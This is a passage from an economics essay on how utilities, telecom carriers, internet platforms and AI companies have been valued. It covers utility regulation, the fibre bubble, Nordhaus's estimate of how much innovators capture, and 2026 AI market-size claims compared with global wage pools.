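| Their securities in public hands | over $1.6 billion | $345 million |
| Defaulted on interest and offered new terms | 23 | 16 |
| Their securities in public hands | over $530 million | $154 million |

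Operating companies were safer than holding companies, but some of their investors also missed dividends. According to the SEC, the public held about $1.5 billion of operating companies' preferred shares at the end of 1938, and dividends were overdue on $412 million of these. Dividends were overdue on more than half of the $2 billion of preferred shares in holding companies. American electricity was therefore a poor investment in the 1930s mainly for people who had invested through holding companies with several layers of debt.

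### The 1935 Act and the Hope decision

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935. Its main provision, which opponents called the "death sentence", limited each holding company to a single connected system of utilities in one region, with some exceptions, and to businesses closely related to running that system. The Act allowed at most two layers of holding companies above a power company. A parent could no longer borrow from its utilities, and its service companies had to work for them at cost. The SEC had to approve new securities and acquisitions.

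The holding companies fought the law in court for more than a decade. By the time the Supreme Court upheld its main provisions in 1946, they had given up their interests in 399 subsidiaries with assets of more than $6 billion, as Huitt reports. Congress loosened the Act in 1992 to let utilities own independent power producers, and repealed it in 2005. For 70 years the Act kept the industry close to a form that commissions could supervise, regional companies whose main asset was their own plant.

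Another law passed in 1935, the Federal Power Act, gave a federal commission authority over wholesale sales of electricity between states. But regulators still had to value a company's property, and lawyers could argue for years about its "fair value", the standard from *Smyth v. Ames*.

The Supreme Court largely ended the argument in 1944, in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas*. The commission had calculated a rate base of about $33.7 million from what Hope had spent, less depreciation, and allowed the company to earn 6.5% on it. Hope said its property was worth $66 million at current costs and asked for 8%. That would have allowed it to earn about $5.3 million a year, compared with about $2.2 million under the commission's order.

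The Court accepted the commission's figures. Justice William Douglas pointed out that the older rule was circular, because it used a gas company's value to set prices when that value depends on the prices the company can charge. The Court would judge the result instead of the method. Investors should earn about as much on the money they had put in as they could on other investments with similar risks, and enough for the company to keep its credit and raise new capital.

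### Why a regulated company's value stays near its rate base

The *Hope* standard directly affects what utilities are worth. Suppose a company has a rate base of $100 million, is allowed to earn 7%, and expands its plant by 3% a year. In the first year it earns $7 million and reinvests $3 million, leaving $4 million for shareholders and lenders. That amount then grows by 3% a year along with the company.

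A payment that grows forever is worth next year's payment divided by the gap between the return investors need and the growth rate. The return investors need is the company's cost of capital. If it is 6%, the company is worth $4 million ÷ (6% − 3%), or $133 million. The general formula is:

Value ÷ rate base = (allowed return − growth) ÷ (cost of capital − growth)

With a cost of capital of 6%, it gives these ratios:

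| Allowed return | No growth | 3% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7% | 1.17 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 8% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 |

When a utility's allowed return equals its cost of capital, each dollar of new plant is worth the dollar investors paid for it, so the company is worth its rate base however fast it grows. Growth adds value only if the company earns more than its cost of capital, and destroys value if it earns less.

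Regulators tend to push the ratio back towards one. If a company earns too much, its commission can lower the allowed return at the next price review. If it earns too little to raise capital, it has a strong case for an increase under *Hope*. High returns add little to a company's market value if investors expect them to be temporary. For example, a company that earns 7% for five years and 6% afterwards, with no growth, is worth only about 4% more than its rate base.

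Regulatory commissions can take years to adjust the returns they allow utilities to earn. In the 1970s, interest rates rose faster than allowed returns, and many utilities' shares sold for less than book value.

The formula also shows how optimistic the prices of 1929 were. Commonwealth Edison's shares sold for 35 times earnings and 3.31 times book value, so the company was earning about 9.5% on book value. If shareholders required a 7% return, the price made sense only if the company could keep earning 9.5% and grow by about 6% a year forever. (This applies the formula to shareholders' capital, with book value in place of the rate base.) Growth of 6% would not have seemed absurd, since the country's electricity output had grown by about 13% a year since 1907. But investors also had to believe that no commission would ever reduce the return. Their one reasonable excuse was that *Smyth v.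 Ames* might have let a company claim a rate base well above its book value.

Investors are far less optimistic about utilities today. In January 2026 American power companies were worth 1.57 times their capital, which by this formula corresponds to growth of about 1.7% a year.

### Data centres and utility valuations

Americans used about as much electricity in the early 2020s as in the mid-2000s, and investors bought utility shares mainly for their steady dividends. Data centres have changed this. *US Utilities* (Miller and Bischof, 2025) forecast that data centres' electricity use would triple between 2024 and 2030, from 3% of the national total to 10%. By September 2025 the paper's index of utility shares had risen 70% from its low in late 2023, more than any other sector except technology. The index's dividend yield had fallen to 3%, possibly the lowest ever.

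Higher earnings multiples explain part of the rise. At the start of 2024, investors paid 15.8 times the next year's expected earnings for utilities. By November 2025 they were paying about 18.5 times, against a historical average of 15, according to State Street's *From defensive to dynamic* (2025). The multiple for utilities therefore rose by 17%, while the multiple for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 11% over the same period, from roughly 19.5 to 21.7. Much of the increase at utilities was part of a general rise in share prices, and expectations of lower interest rates also helped.

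Faster growth could account for an increase of this size. If a utility is allowed to earn 7% and investors require 6%, raising expected growth from 2% to 4% a year lifts its value from 1.25 to 1.5 times its rate base, a gain of 20%. If it is allowed to earn only 6%, faster growth does not raise its value relative to its rate base.

A utility's total value can still rise a great deal in that case, because investors are putting in more money. State Street reports that utilities plan to invest more than $1 trillion through 2029. If they earn only their cost of capital on that investment, each dollar that shareholders and lenders put into new plant adds a dollar to enterprise value.

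The gains have been uneven. Shares of Entergy, which supplies power in Louisiana and nearby states, rose nearly 150% from the start of 2024 to July 2026. Good (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that investors now distinguish mainly between utilities that expect earnings to grow by at least 8% a year and those that don't. Analysts had expected independent power producers, which sell at market prices, to gain most from data centres, but regulated utilities won much of the business.

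Independent producers have no rate base to anchor their value. In September 2025 Vistra, one of the largest, was trading at 3.4 times what Miller and Bischof thought it was worth. The ratio was 1.32 for Entergy, a regulated utility, and close to 1 for several others.

The main risk is that a utility builds a power station for a data centre that closes early or never opens. Its regulator must then decide whether investors or other customers should bear the loss. Many utilities now ask large customers to sign contracts of 15 years or more and to pay for a minimum amount of power whether they use it or not. In Indiana, NiSource is building plants for data centres through a separate company so that households don't pay for them. Some investors remain wary because they remember the early 2000s, when more than a dozen utilities moved into unregulated power and several went bankrupt.

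### A century of value and revenue

The long-run figures come from several sources that don't measure quite the same thing:

| Billions of dollars | 1902 | 1929 | 1960 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital invested | 0.5 | about 10.6 | no comparable figure | about 1,650 |
| Market value of shares | no figure | 14.8 | no figure | 1,420 |
| Enterprise value | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2,480 |
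| Yearly revenue | 0.09 | 1.94 | about 12 | 639 |
| GDP | about 24 | 105 | 542 | 32,500 |
| Capital ÷ GDP | 2% | 10% | – | 5% |
| Shares ÷ GDP | – | 14% | – | 4% |
| Enterprise value ÷ GDP | – | – | – | 8% |
| Revenue ÷ GDP | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Several definitions change along the way:

- **Capital** in 1902 and 1929 is what plant had cost, including city-owned plant, according to the federal census of the industry. The 1929 figure is an estimate between the censuses of 1927 and 1932, and it includes write-ups. That census ended in 1937. The latest figure covers only the sixty listed companies, after depreciation, and is worked out from NYU Stern's ratios.
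- **Market value** in 1929 covers the New York Stock Exchange alone. It probably includes gas companies, and it counts some assets twice where both a parent and its subsidiary were listed.
- **Revenue** in 1960 is what all suppliers, public and private, charged for about 690 billion kilowatt-hours at an average of 1.8 cents. The 2025 figure leaves out city-owned utilities and most cooperatives, but it counts power twice when one company generates it and another resells it.

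The revenue figures are the best evidence for the view that the sellers of an essential technology can remain a small part of the economy. Americans now use more than forty times as much electricity as in 1929, but it still costs them about 2% of GDP, mainly because it became cheaper. The 1929 price of 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would be about 40 cents in today's money, and the average customer in 2025 paid about 14 cents.

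Utilities made up 18% of the stock market's value in 1929 and about 2% in 2026, though their revenue was a similar share of GDP in both years. Two changes of roughly equal size explain the drop. The total value of utility shares fell from 14% of GDP to 4%, while the value of the whole stock market rose from about 80% of GDP to 215%. A prediction of what the owners of a new technology could be worth would therefore be very different if it were based on the utilities of 1929 rather than those of today.

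The table also can't show what electricity companies would be worth if they could set their own prices, because a regulated price is partly a political choice. If commissions raised the allowed return by one percentage point on all $1.65 trillion of capital, the listed companies would need about $16.5 billion more a year before tax, which would raise customers' bills by about 3%. The companies' value would rise by 25% if they had been earning 7%, growing by 3% and paying 6% for capital.

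## Telecommunications and internet companies after 1996, and Nordhaus's estimate

State commissions tied the value of an electric utility to the cost of its plant, but nothing similar applied to the companies that laid long-distance fibre-optic cable across the United States in the late 1990s. These companies set their own prices, and rivals could build competing networks. By 2002, much of their cable was worth a small fraction of what it had cost.

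*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It attributes both to new technology and new regulation, which made demand very hard to forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local telephone service to competition. In *Remarks of Michael K. Powell* (2002), the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told investors that the government had given new companies "extraordinary advantages" and had signalled that it would protect them from failure, but the government could not make investors keep funding them.

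### The traffic forecasts

American internet traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth myths* that from 1997 it doubled only once a year. Journalists, analysts and officials kept repeating the earlier rate. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Odlyzko (2010) recalls in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* that the department attributed the claim to UUNET, the internet division of the telephone company WorldCom. He adds that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about their own network.

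Few people could check the claim. While AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance calls, it published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve new lines. After the government broke up the company in 1984, each carrier kept its figures secret, according to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. Odlyzko, who later wrote the studies of the Railway Mania, worked at AT&T during the boom. Early in 1998 he reported that the company's internet traffic had only doubled in the previous year, but few people in the industry paid attention.

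Simple arithmetic also contradicts the claim. Reliable statistics put traffic at about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If it had doubled every three months for six years, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Each of the country's roughly 150 million users would have been receiving about five million bits a second, day and night, when most had modems that could manage only 56,000. Odlyzko estimated that actual traffic was 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month.

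Forecasters made a second mistake when they applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only a tenth of its bandwidth. The growth rates in Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* allow a better forecast for the next four years:

| | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth after four years |
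|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand should therefore have grown fourfold by the end of 2001, and by Odlyzko's estimate it did. Carriers increased their capacity about 500-fold. They laid enough cable to make the long-distance network five times as large, and new equipment let each strand carry up to a hundred times as much by sending many colours of light through it. If internet traffic had really grown tenfold every year, total demand would have risen a thousandfold, and even this capacity would have been too little.

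The glut was mainly on long-distance routes. *Growth in the "New Economy"* reports that the total length of fibre in the United States grew by 18% a year in the late 1990s, more slowly than at the start of the decade. Local telephone companies, which owned about two thirds of the fibre, were laying it more slowly than before.

### Why carriers built the same routes

Most carriers laid cable between the same cities and along the same routes, according to Lightwave's *Don’t go there*. In Washington, D.C., carriers dug up the streets so often that the mayor halted trenching for a time. A consultant told Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company was laying fibre "next to what was put there last month".

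This was less foolish for each company than for the industry. Suppose carriers between two cities take in $100 million a year, and each network needs $30 million a year to cover its costs and pay its investors, so the route can support three networks. If everyone expects demand to grow tenfold within a year, the route seems to have room for thirty, and a company planning the tenth has no reason to worry about the other nine. If demand only doubles, the ten networks share $200 million and each gets $20 million, which is too little even if nobody cuts prices.

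More than a dozen companies relied on the traffic claim when they built expensive networks, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. They built far more than they needed at first. Many laid four pipes, called conduits, but pulled cable through only one, because digging again later would have been expensive.

Even a company with a sensible forecast of demand could fail. Global Crossing planned to sell transatlantic capacity to new carriers that would otherwise have had to pay the established telephone companies' high prices. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, says that its business plan assumed demand would double each year, which was about right. But the plan also assumed, wrongly, that rivals would struggle to get undersea cable, cable-laying ships and permits. Many rivals entered the market because they believed the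 inflated traffic figures. Global Crossing's expansion into land networks added to its troubles, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt.

### Falling prices and the losses

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years to mid-2002. At that rate, a carrier has to sell eight times as much bandwidth after two years to keep its revenue level. Internet traffic was growing about fourfold every two years, so the revenue from carrying it would have halved.

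By late 2002 a single strand of optical fibre with the best equipment could carry 800 billion bits a second, while traffic on all American internet backbones, the long-distance parts of the networks, averaged about 300 billion. Odlyzko calculated that carrying all that traffic at the going price would have cost about $2 billion a year. American organisations were spending about $15 billion a year on internet connections, but most of that paid for the last stretch to the customer, where there was no excess capacity.

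Odlyzko later put the capital spent in the American telecom bubble at $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, and judged that about $100 billion of it was wasted on long-distance fibre. Shareholders' losses were much larger. Powell cited a reported $2 trillion fall in market value, along with more than 60 bankruptcies and nearly 500,000 lost jobs. The $2 trillion was how much less investors would pay for the shares in 2002 than at the peak. Most of it had never been spent on cable or anything else, and anyone who had sold at the peak kept the money.

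Companies that made the equipment fell as far in value as those that bought it. The stock market valued JDS Uniphase, a maker of optical components, at $181 billion in the summer of 2000, but Hecht reports that it was later worth a few billion. WorldCom, worth $168 billion in 1999, went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion.

Lenders lost heavily too, unlike those who had lent to British railways in the 1840s. Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, found that in 2002 companies defaulted on a record $96.9 billion of high-yield bonds, which are bonds with low credit ratings. Telecom and other communications companies accounted for just over half, and their bondholders recovered an average of 16.6 cents on the dollar, losing about $42 billion. WorldCom had a good credit rating until May 2002. Within two months it had defaulted on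 about $30 billion of bonds, which were then worth 12 to 14 cents on the dollar.

The collapse also spread to companies that had not borrowed recklessly. When a bankrupt carrier writes off its debt, or a buyer buys its network for a few cents on the dollar, the cable stays in the ground, and its owner can profit at prices that would ruin a company still paying for construction.

### Who used the spare fibre

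Universities were among the buyers of "dark fibre", cable that a carrier has laid but not equipped. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a federal survey in which the share of research institutions using it to connect to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011. Mobile phone companies bought it to connect their masts. In a 2013 survey of wholesale customers, 27% were buying dark fibre. Some carriers were reluctant to sell it because it was a commodity and the buyer might turn out to be a competitor.

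Internet companies gained most from the cheap bandwidth, including those that had never bought a cable. Odlyzko estimated that at 2002 prices, a home broadband user's share of backbone costs would be about $3 a month. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and neither business would have made sense if long-distance bandwidth had stayed expensive. Odlyzko had been right about the traffic, but in 2002 he expected people to download files and streaming to remain unimportant.

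Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused a decade after the crash, while companies were laying new cable to places the first boom had missed. The common claim that the world eventually grew into that fibre is therefore only partly true. Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any data because better fibre replaced it. The empty conduits stayed useful for longer, and some carriers threaded the new fibre through them. He would like firm data on this, but apparently nobody has collected it.

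The economist Carlota Perez sees such crashes as a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. She argues that speculation pays for the new infrastructure, the bubble bursts, and decades of steadier growth follow. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, counts the canal and railway manias and the 1920s among the earlier cases. The history of fibre fits this sequence fairly well, but the investors who fund the infrastructure don't necessarily own the profitable companies afterwards, and few of the carriers' original shareholders did.

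### Nordhaus's estimate

By Perez's figures, technology companies made up 35% of the American stock market's value at the peak in 2000, and internet companies almost 10%. The Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what share of the gain from innovation these companies would have to keep to be worth so much. He first estimated the share that innovators had kept in the past.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) counted only Schumpeterian profit, the part of profit above the normal return. A company that spends $100 million on research and earns just what its investors require therefore counts as zero, however useful its invention is.

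Nordhaus's model starts with a product that costs $100 to make and, because of competition, sells for $100. An inventor finds a way to make it for $90. If she keeps 7% of the $10 saving, she charges $90.70, earning 70 cents while the buyer saves $9.30. Her share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy her and better products appear. If it shrinks by 20% a year, compounded continuously, she keeps about 2.6% of the saving after five years and about 1% after ten.

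Nordhaus estimated the 7% from official data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He compared two series:

- **Multifactor productivity growth**, the growth in output that more labour and capital can't explain. This stands for innovation.
- **Property income divided by total costs**, a broad profit margin that includes interest and rent.

If innovators keep much of what they create, the margin should be higher when productivity is growing quickly. It was, but only slightly. In one version of the calculation, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a margin 0.39 points higher. Profits that fade by 20% a year add up to five times the first year's profit, so the first-year share is a fifth of 0.39, or 7.8%. (The formula printed in the paper contains an error and would give more than 100%, but the results in its table follow this calculation.) Eight versions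 gave shares between 5.9% and 10.4%, and Nordhaus took 7% as his central figure.

The last step is to add up the gains over time. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year and discounted future profits at 10%. Suppose an innovation saves $100 in its first year and the saving then grows with the economy forever:

Value of the whole gain = 100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) = $1,429

Value of the innovator's part = 7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03) = $26

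The innovator's capture share is 1.8%. Nordhaus reports 2.2%, which the calculation gives if the initial share is 8.3%, the average of his eight estimates. His range is 1.3% to 3.3%.

Most of the drop from 7% to 2% happens because the innovator's profit fades while the saving to buyers never does. The discount rate therefore matters a great deal, since a lower rate gives more weight to the distant years when buyers have nearly all of the gain. Nordhaus assumed the 20% decay rate too. It is consistent with how quickly companies let their patents lapse, but other researchers' estimates ran from 10% to 25%. The same formula gives these capture shares for other assumptions:

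| Yearly decay | Initial share, average of his eight estimates | Discounted at 5% | Discounted at 10% | Discounted at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

Faster decay makes little difference because Nordhaus's method then yields a higher initial share to match the same profits. The capture share could be anywhere from a third of 2.2% to nearly double it, but would still be small.

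### What the share prices of 2000 required

Nordhaus then applied his model to the "new economy" of computers, software and communications. He supposed that this sector made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and that its productivity began to grow by 15% a year. It would then add about $75 billion of new gains in the first year and a similar or larger amount each year after that.

If the companies could keep 90% of those gains for a long time, their value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise in the value of new-economy shares between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, it would rise by only $410 billion. A footnote gives the higher share as half rather than 90%, but 90% fits the fall to $410 billion better because the companies' value is roughly proportional to the share they keep. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises Nordhaus's suggestion that investors may have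 helped inflate the bubble by overestimating how much of the gains these companies could keep.

However, investors need not have believed that companies would keep 90% of the gain. The increase in value also depends on the size of the gain, and investors who thought traffic would grow tenfold each year expected a much larger gain than Nordhaus allowed for. Fibre investors overestimated both, because they expected too much demand and thought that carriers could hold their prices.

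Nordhaus expected new-economy companies to keep even less of the value they created than the average innovator. They lost money in 2000, and rivals could enter easily. Toys "R" Us quickly adopted the ideas of the online shop eToys. Information is also expensive to produce but almost free to copy. Around 1984, a rival to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have needed a large number of scholars, but by 2004 an encyclopedia on a disc or website cost very little to produce.

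### How far to trust the 2.2%

The normal return that Nordhaus left out may be most of what innovators receive. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, provides a way to gauge this. The United States spends about 2.7% of GDP a year on research and development, and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If each year's research produces that growth and the increase is permanent, it is worth 36% of GDP when discounted at 5%, or about $13 for each dollar of research. More cautious assumptions, such as long delays and a large role for other investment, still gave at least $4.

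If innovators as a group only recover their costs with a normal return, they receive $1 of every $13, or 7.5% of the gain, and as much as 25% if the total gain is $4. The true shares are somewhat lower because governments pay for part of the research. Nordhaus would count both shares as zero, so the 2.2% is the wrong number for estimating the total value of innovative companies, which includes the capital investors have put in.

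Using national totals to estimate the share of innovation's gains that companies keep has other problems. In a boom, companies use their plant more fully, which raises both profits and measured productivity without any innovation. This would make the estimate too high, although ten-year averages, which smooth out most booms, gave slightly higher shares than the yearly data. Nordhaus also tried to estimate the decay rate from the same figures, but got nonsensical results and gave up. American companies profit abroad from their own inventions and at home from foreign ones, and he couldn't tell whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. Some of the gain also goes to founders and engineers as pay, which counts as a cost in the data.

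An average over the whole economy is a poor guide to any single company. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their inventions, while farmers became far more productive without becoming very profitable. One company can also gain at another's expense, and the gain and loss cancel out in the national figures.

Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman measured the gains company by company in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017). They took American patents granted between 1926 and 2010 and looked at how far the company's shares moved, relative to the market, in the three days after each grant. The average patent was worth about $10 million in 1982 prices and the median about $3 million, so a small number of patents accounted for much of the value. Companies with valuable patents grew faster over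 the next five years, while their competitors shrank.

Their results measure what a patent is worth to its owner, not what everyone else gains from it, so they don't contradict Nordhaus. They show why an investor who owns the right company can do very well even if innovators as a group keep little, though an investor who owns the whole industry also owns the companies that lose.

His data also end in 2001, when some of the most profitable companies in history were still small or did not exist. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that American companies' average markup over the cost of an extra unit rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of the increase, but if the estimate is even partly right, owners may now keep more of the gains than they did in Nordhaus's period.

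### The companies that kept more

Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 most people thought online search and advertising had no future as businesses. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had argued in 1998 that advertising would bias a search engine against its users. At the end of 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple and Microsoft were each worth more than $3 trillion, and more than twice as much as all sixty listed American utilities combined.

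These companies, along with Amazon and Facebook's owner Meta, are called platforms because they connect groups that need one another, such as shoppers and sellers or phone owners and app developers. They are the main evidence against treating 2.2% as a ceiling. Meta kept 38% of its 2024 revenue as net profit, compared with 13% for the utilities.

Part of the explanation is network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people use it. A new social network may have better software than Facebook, but it is useless to someone whose friends aren't on it, and Facebook's users can't take their friends with them. Telephone and internet networks have even stronger network effects, but carriers couldn't keep the benefit because they connect to one another, so a customer can switch to a cheaper carrier and still call everyone.

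Platforms also benefited because their marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, was low. A low marginal cost widens a company's margin if it has no close rivals but destroys the margin if it has many. Carrying extra data through an empty fibre costs almost nothing, and this ruined the carriers because they undercut one another to sell much the same bandwidth. Google can also answer another search for a fraction of a cent, but its rivals struggled to match its results and its base of advertisers.

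Auctioning the advertising space beside its results also helps Google capture value. People search for free, and advertisers pay for clicks. Suppose a click is worth $50 of profit to one plumber and $45 to another. In the kind of auction Google made popular, the first plumber wins and pays about $45, the most the second would pay, so Google gets 90% of what the click is worth to him.

Platforms also control distribution or pay the companies that do. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against it. Apple received the largest part, and a witness revealed that it gets 36% of the revenue from searches in its Safari browser. Apple could demand this because it chooses the default search engine on hundreds of millions of iPhones. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had used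 such agreements to maintain an illegal monopoly. If he was right, some of the profit that Google's shareholders receive comes from keeping rivals out rather than from innovation.

The later success of platforms doesn't mean that investors were right in 2000. To return 10% a year, the $5.8 trillion in Nordhaus's example would have had to grow to about $24 trillion by 2015, including dividends. Hecht notes that the index for NASDAQ, the exchange where most technology companies were listed, first passed 5,000 in March 2000 and did not get back above that level until 2015. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, and Facebook in 2012. Amazon was already public in 2000, but its shares lost more than 90% of their value before recovering.

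Internet companies and fibre carriers differed more sharply in how much capital they used. Odlyzko estimates that the American dot-com bubble consumed only $10–20 billion, about a tenth of what the carriers spent, and that Yahoo alone had more than repaid it by 2008.

### What users of free services gain

Users pay nothing for search or social media, so economists can't use prices and sales to estimate how much users gain. They have to ask people how much they would need to be paid to go without these services.

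For *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered American Facebook users various sums to give it up for a month, and held some of them to their choice so that people had a reason to answer honestly. In 2017 the median user wanted about $38 a month, or roughly $450 a year. In separate surveys with no money at stake, the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without all search engines for a year and $8,400 to go without email.

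Facebook took in about $84 for each user in the United States and Canada in 2017, and about half of its worldwide revenue was operating profit. If the margin was the same in North America, it earned $42 a user before tax while the user gained $450. By this rough calculation, Facebook's owners captured about 8.5% of the combined gain, including their normal return. Counting any gain to advertisers would lower that share.

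The answers may greatly overstate what people gain, though, because someone who leaves a social network alone loses touch with everyone who stays. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez and Christopher Roth tested this with American students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up.

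If Facebook's users gained only a quarter of what the first experiment implies, its owners kept 27% of the total. The search figures also need caution, because they measure the value of having any search engine at all, and most people who lost Google would use another one. Google's contribution is the difference between its results and those of the next best search engine, and nobody has a good estimate of what that difference is worth to users.

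## Pricing AI companies against wages, 2023–2026

AI companies point to wages as their potential market, whereas promoters in the dot-com boom cited the growth of internet traffic. Wages are a far larger sum than the gas bills that Edison's backers hoped to take over.

### From software budgets to payrolls

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, analysts at first treated AI mostly as a new kind of software. Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2023 that the market for generative AI software was worth $150 billion, compared with $685 billion for the whole software industry.

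Venture capitalists soon went further, arguing that if a model finishes a task by itself, it competes with the employee or contractor who used to do it, so its market includes their pay. In 2024 the investment firm Foundation Capital estimated this market at $4.6 trillion, counting salaries and outsourced services.

Claims made in 2026 were several times larger. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, claimed a total addressable market (TAM) of $28.5 trillion before listing its shares in June. Damodaran writes in the NYU Stern slides that bankers put xAI's market at $22 trillion. If the two figures use the same definitions, AI made up about three quarters of the total.

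In August *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to claim a potential market of more than $30 trillion. The company started its estimate from all the work that AI models could complete, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion the year before, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure.

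Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd because American GDP is only $32.5 trillion. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic sells worldwide and world GDP is about $120 trillion. Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC told Nolan that professional investors would treat the number as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts, while small investors might take it literally.

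Even if the number is right, most of the money may never reach an AI company. *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes an entrepreneur in San Jose who had a team of 20 two years ago. He now gets more done with a core team of two and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, though he credits AI with only part of the change. At the American average for computing jobs, about $113,000, eighteen salaries come to about $2 million a year. Two of Claude's most expensive individual subscriptions cost $4,800 a year, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Heavy users pay for extra usage on top, but they would need an enormous amount of it to spend close to the old wage bill.

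Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale, came out on October 26 and gave a different figure, valuing the work of the world's knowledge workers in 2025, defined as their wages, at "more than $40 trillion". Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that a prospectus usually narrows its market in steps, from the total to the part the company can serve and then the part it can realistically win. Anthropic gave only the total. It also wrote of making these workers "meaningfully more productive", a more modest aim than replacing them.

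| | Claimed market | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | $0.15 trillion | Generative AI software |
| Foundation Capital, 2024 | $4.6 trillion | Salaries and outsourced services |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $28.5 trillion | All its businesses, mostly AI |
| Anthropic, as reported in August 2026 | over $30 trillion | Work that AI models could complete |
| Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 | over $40 trillion | Wages of the world's knowledge workers |

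### How large is the wage pool?

Official wage data allow a rough check on the last two figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 152 million employees in May 2023, who earned an average of $65,470 a year, or $9.9 trillion in total. The size of the knowledge-work pool depends on which occupational groups it includes, and the bureau reports employment and average pay for each group.

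For the world, the calculation has to be cruder. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, estimates that about 52% of world income goes to labour. With a world GDP of $120 trillion, that comes to about $62 trillion a year. The last column below assumes that knowledge workers receive the same share of this sum as they do of American wages. Each row includes the rows above it:

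| Who counts as a knowledge worker | US employees | US wages, 2023 | Share of all US wages | World pool at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and staff in business, finance, computing, engineering, science, law, arts and media | 33 million | $3.6 trillion | 37% | $23 trillion |
| Plus office and administrative staff | 52 million | $4.5 trillion | 46% | $28 trillion |
| Plus teachers, health professionals and social workers | 72 million | $6.2 trillion | 62% | $39 trillion |
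| Plus sales staff | 85 million | $6.9 trillion | 70% | $43 trillion |

Anthropic's $40 trillion is almost two thirds of everything the world's workers earn. Reaching it by this method requires counting teachers, doctors, nurses and some shop assistants as knowledge workers. Even then the estimate is probably too high, because farming and manual work make up a larger share of total pay in poorer countries than in the United States. The world column also includes employers' social contributions and the earnings of self-employed people, so wages alone would be lower. The $30 trillion figure is easier to reach, since professionals and office staff together come close to it.

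The choice of occupations matters most within the United States, where it nearly doubles the pool. Adding benefits such as health insurance and pensions, which make up about 30% of what American employers spend on staff, would raise the narrowest US figure from $3.6 trillion to about $5.2 trillion. Using 2026 wages instead of 2023 wages would probably add only 10–15%.

Estimates of the world's wage pool depend almost as much on the choice of exchange rate as on the choice of occupations. Economists often adjust GDP for the lower prices in poorer countries, which raises the world total from $120 trillion to about $200 trillion and would enlarge the wage pool in proportion. This adjustment is useful for comparing living standards but not for estimating an American company's revenue, because the company receives only as many dollars as a customer's rupees will buy.

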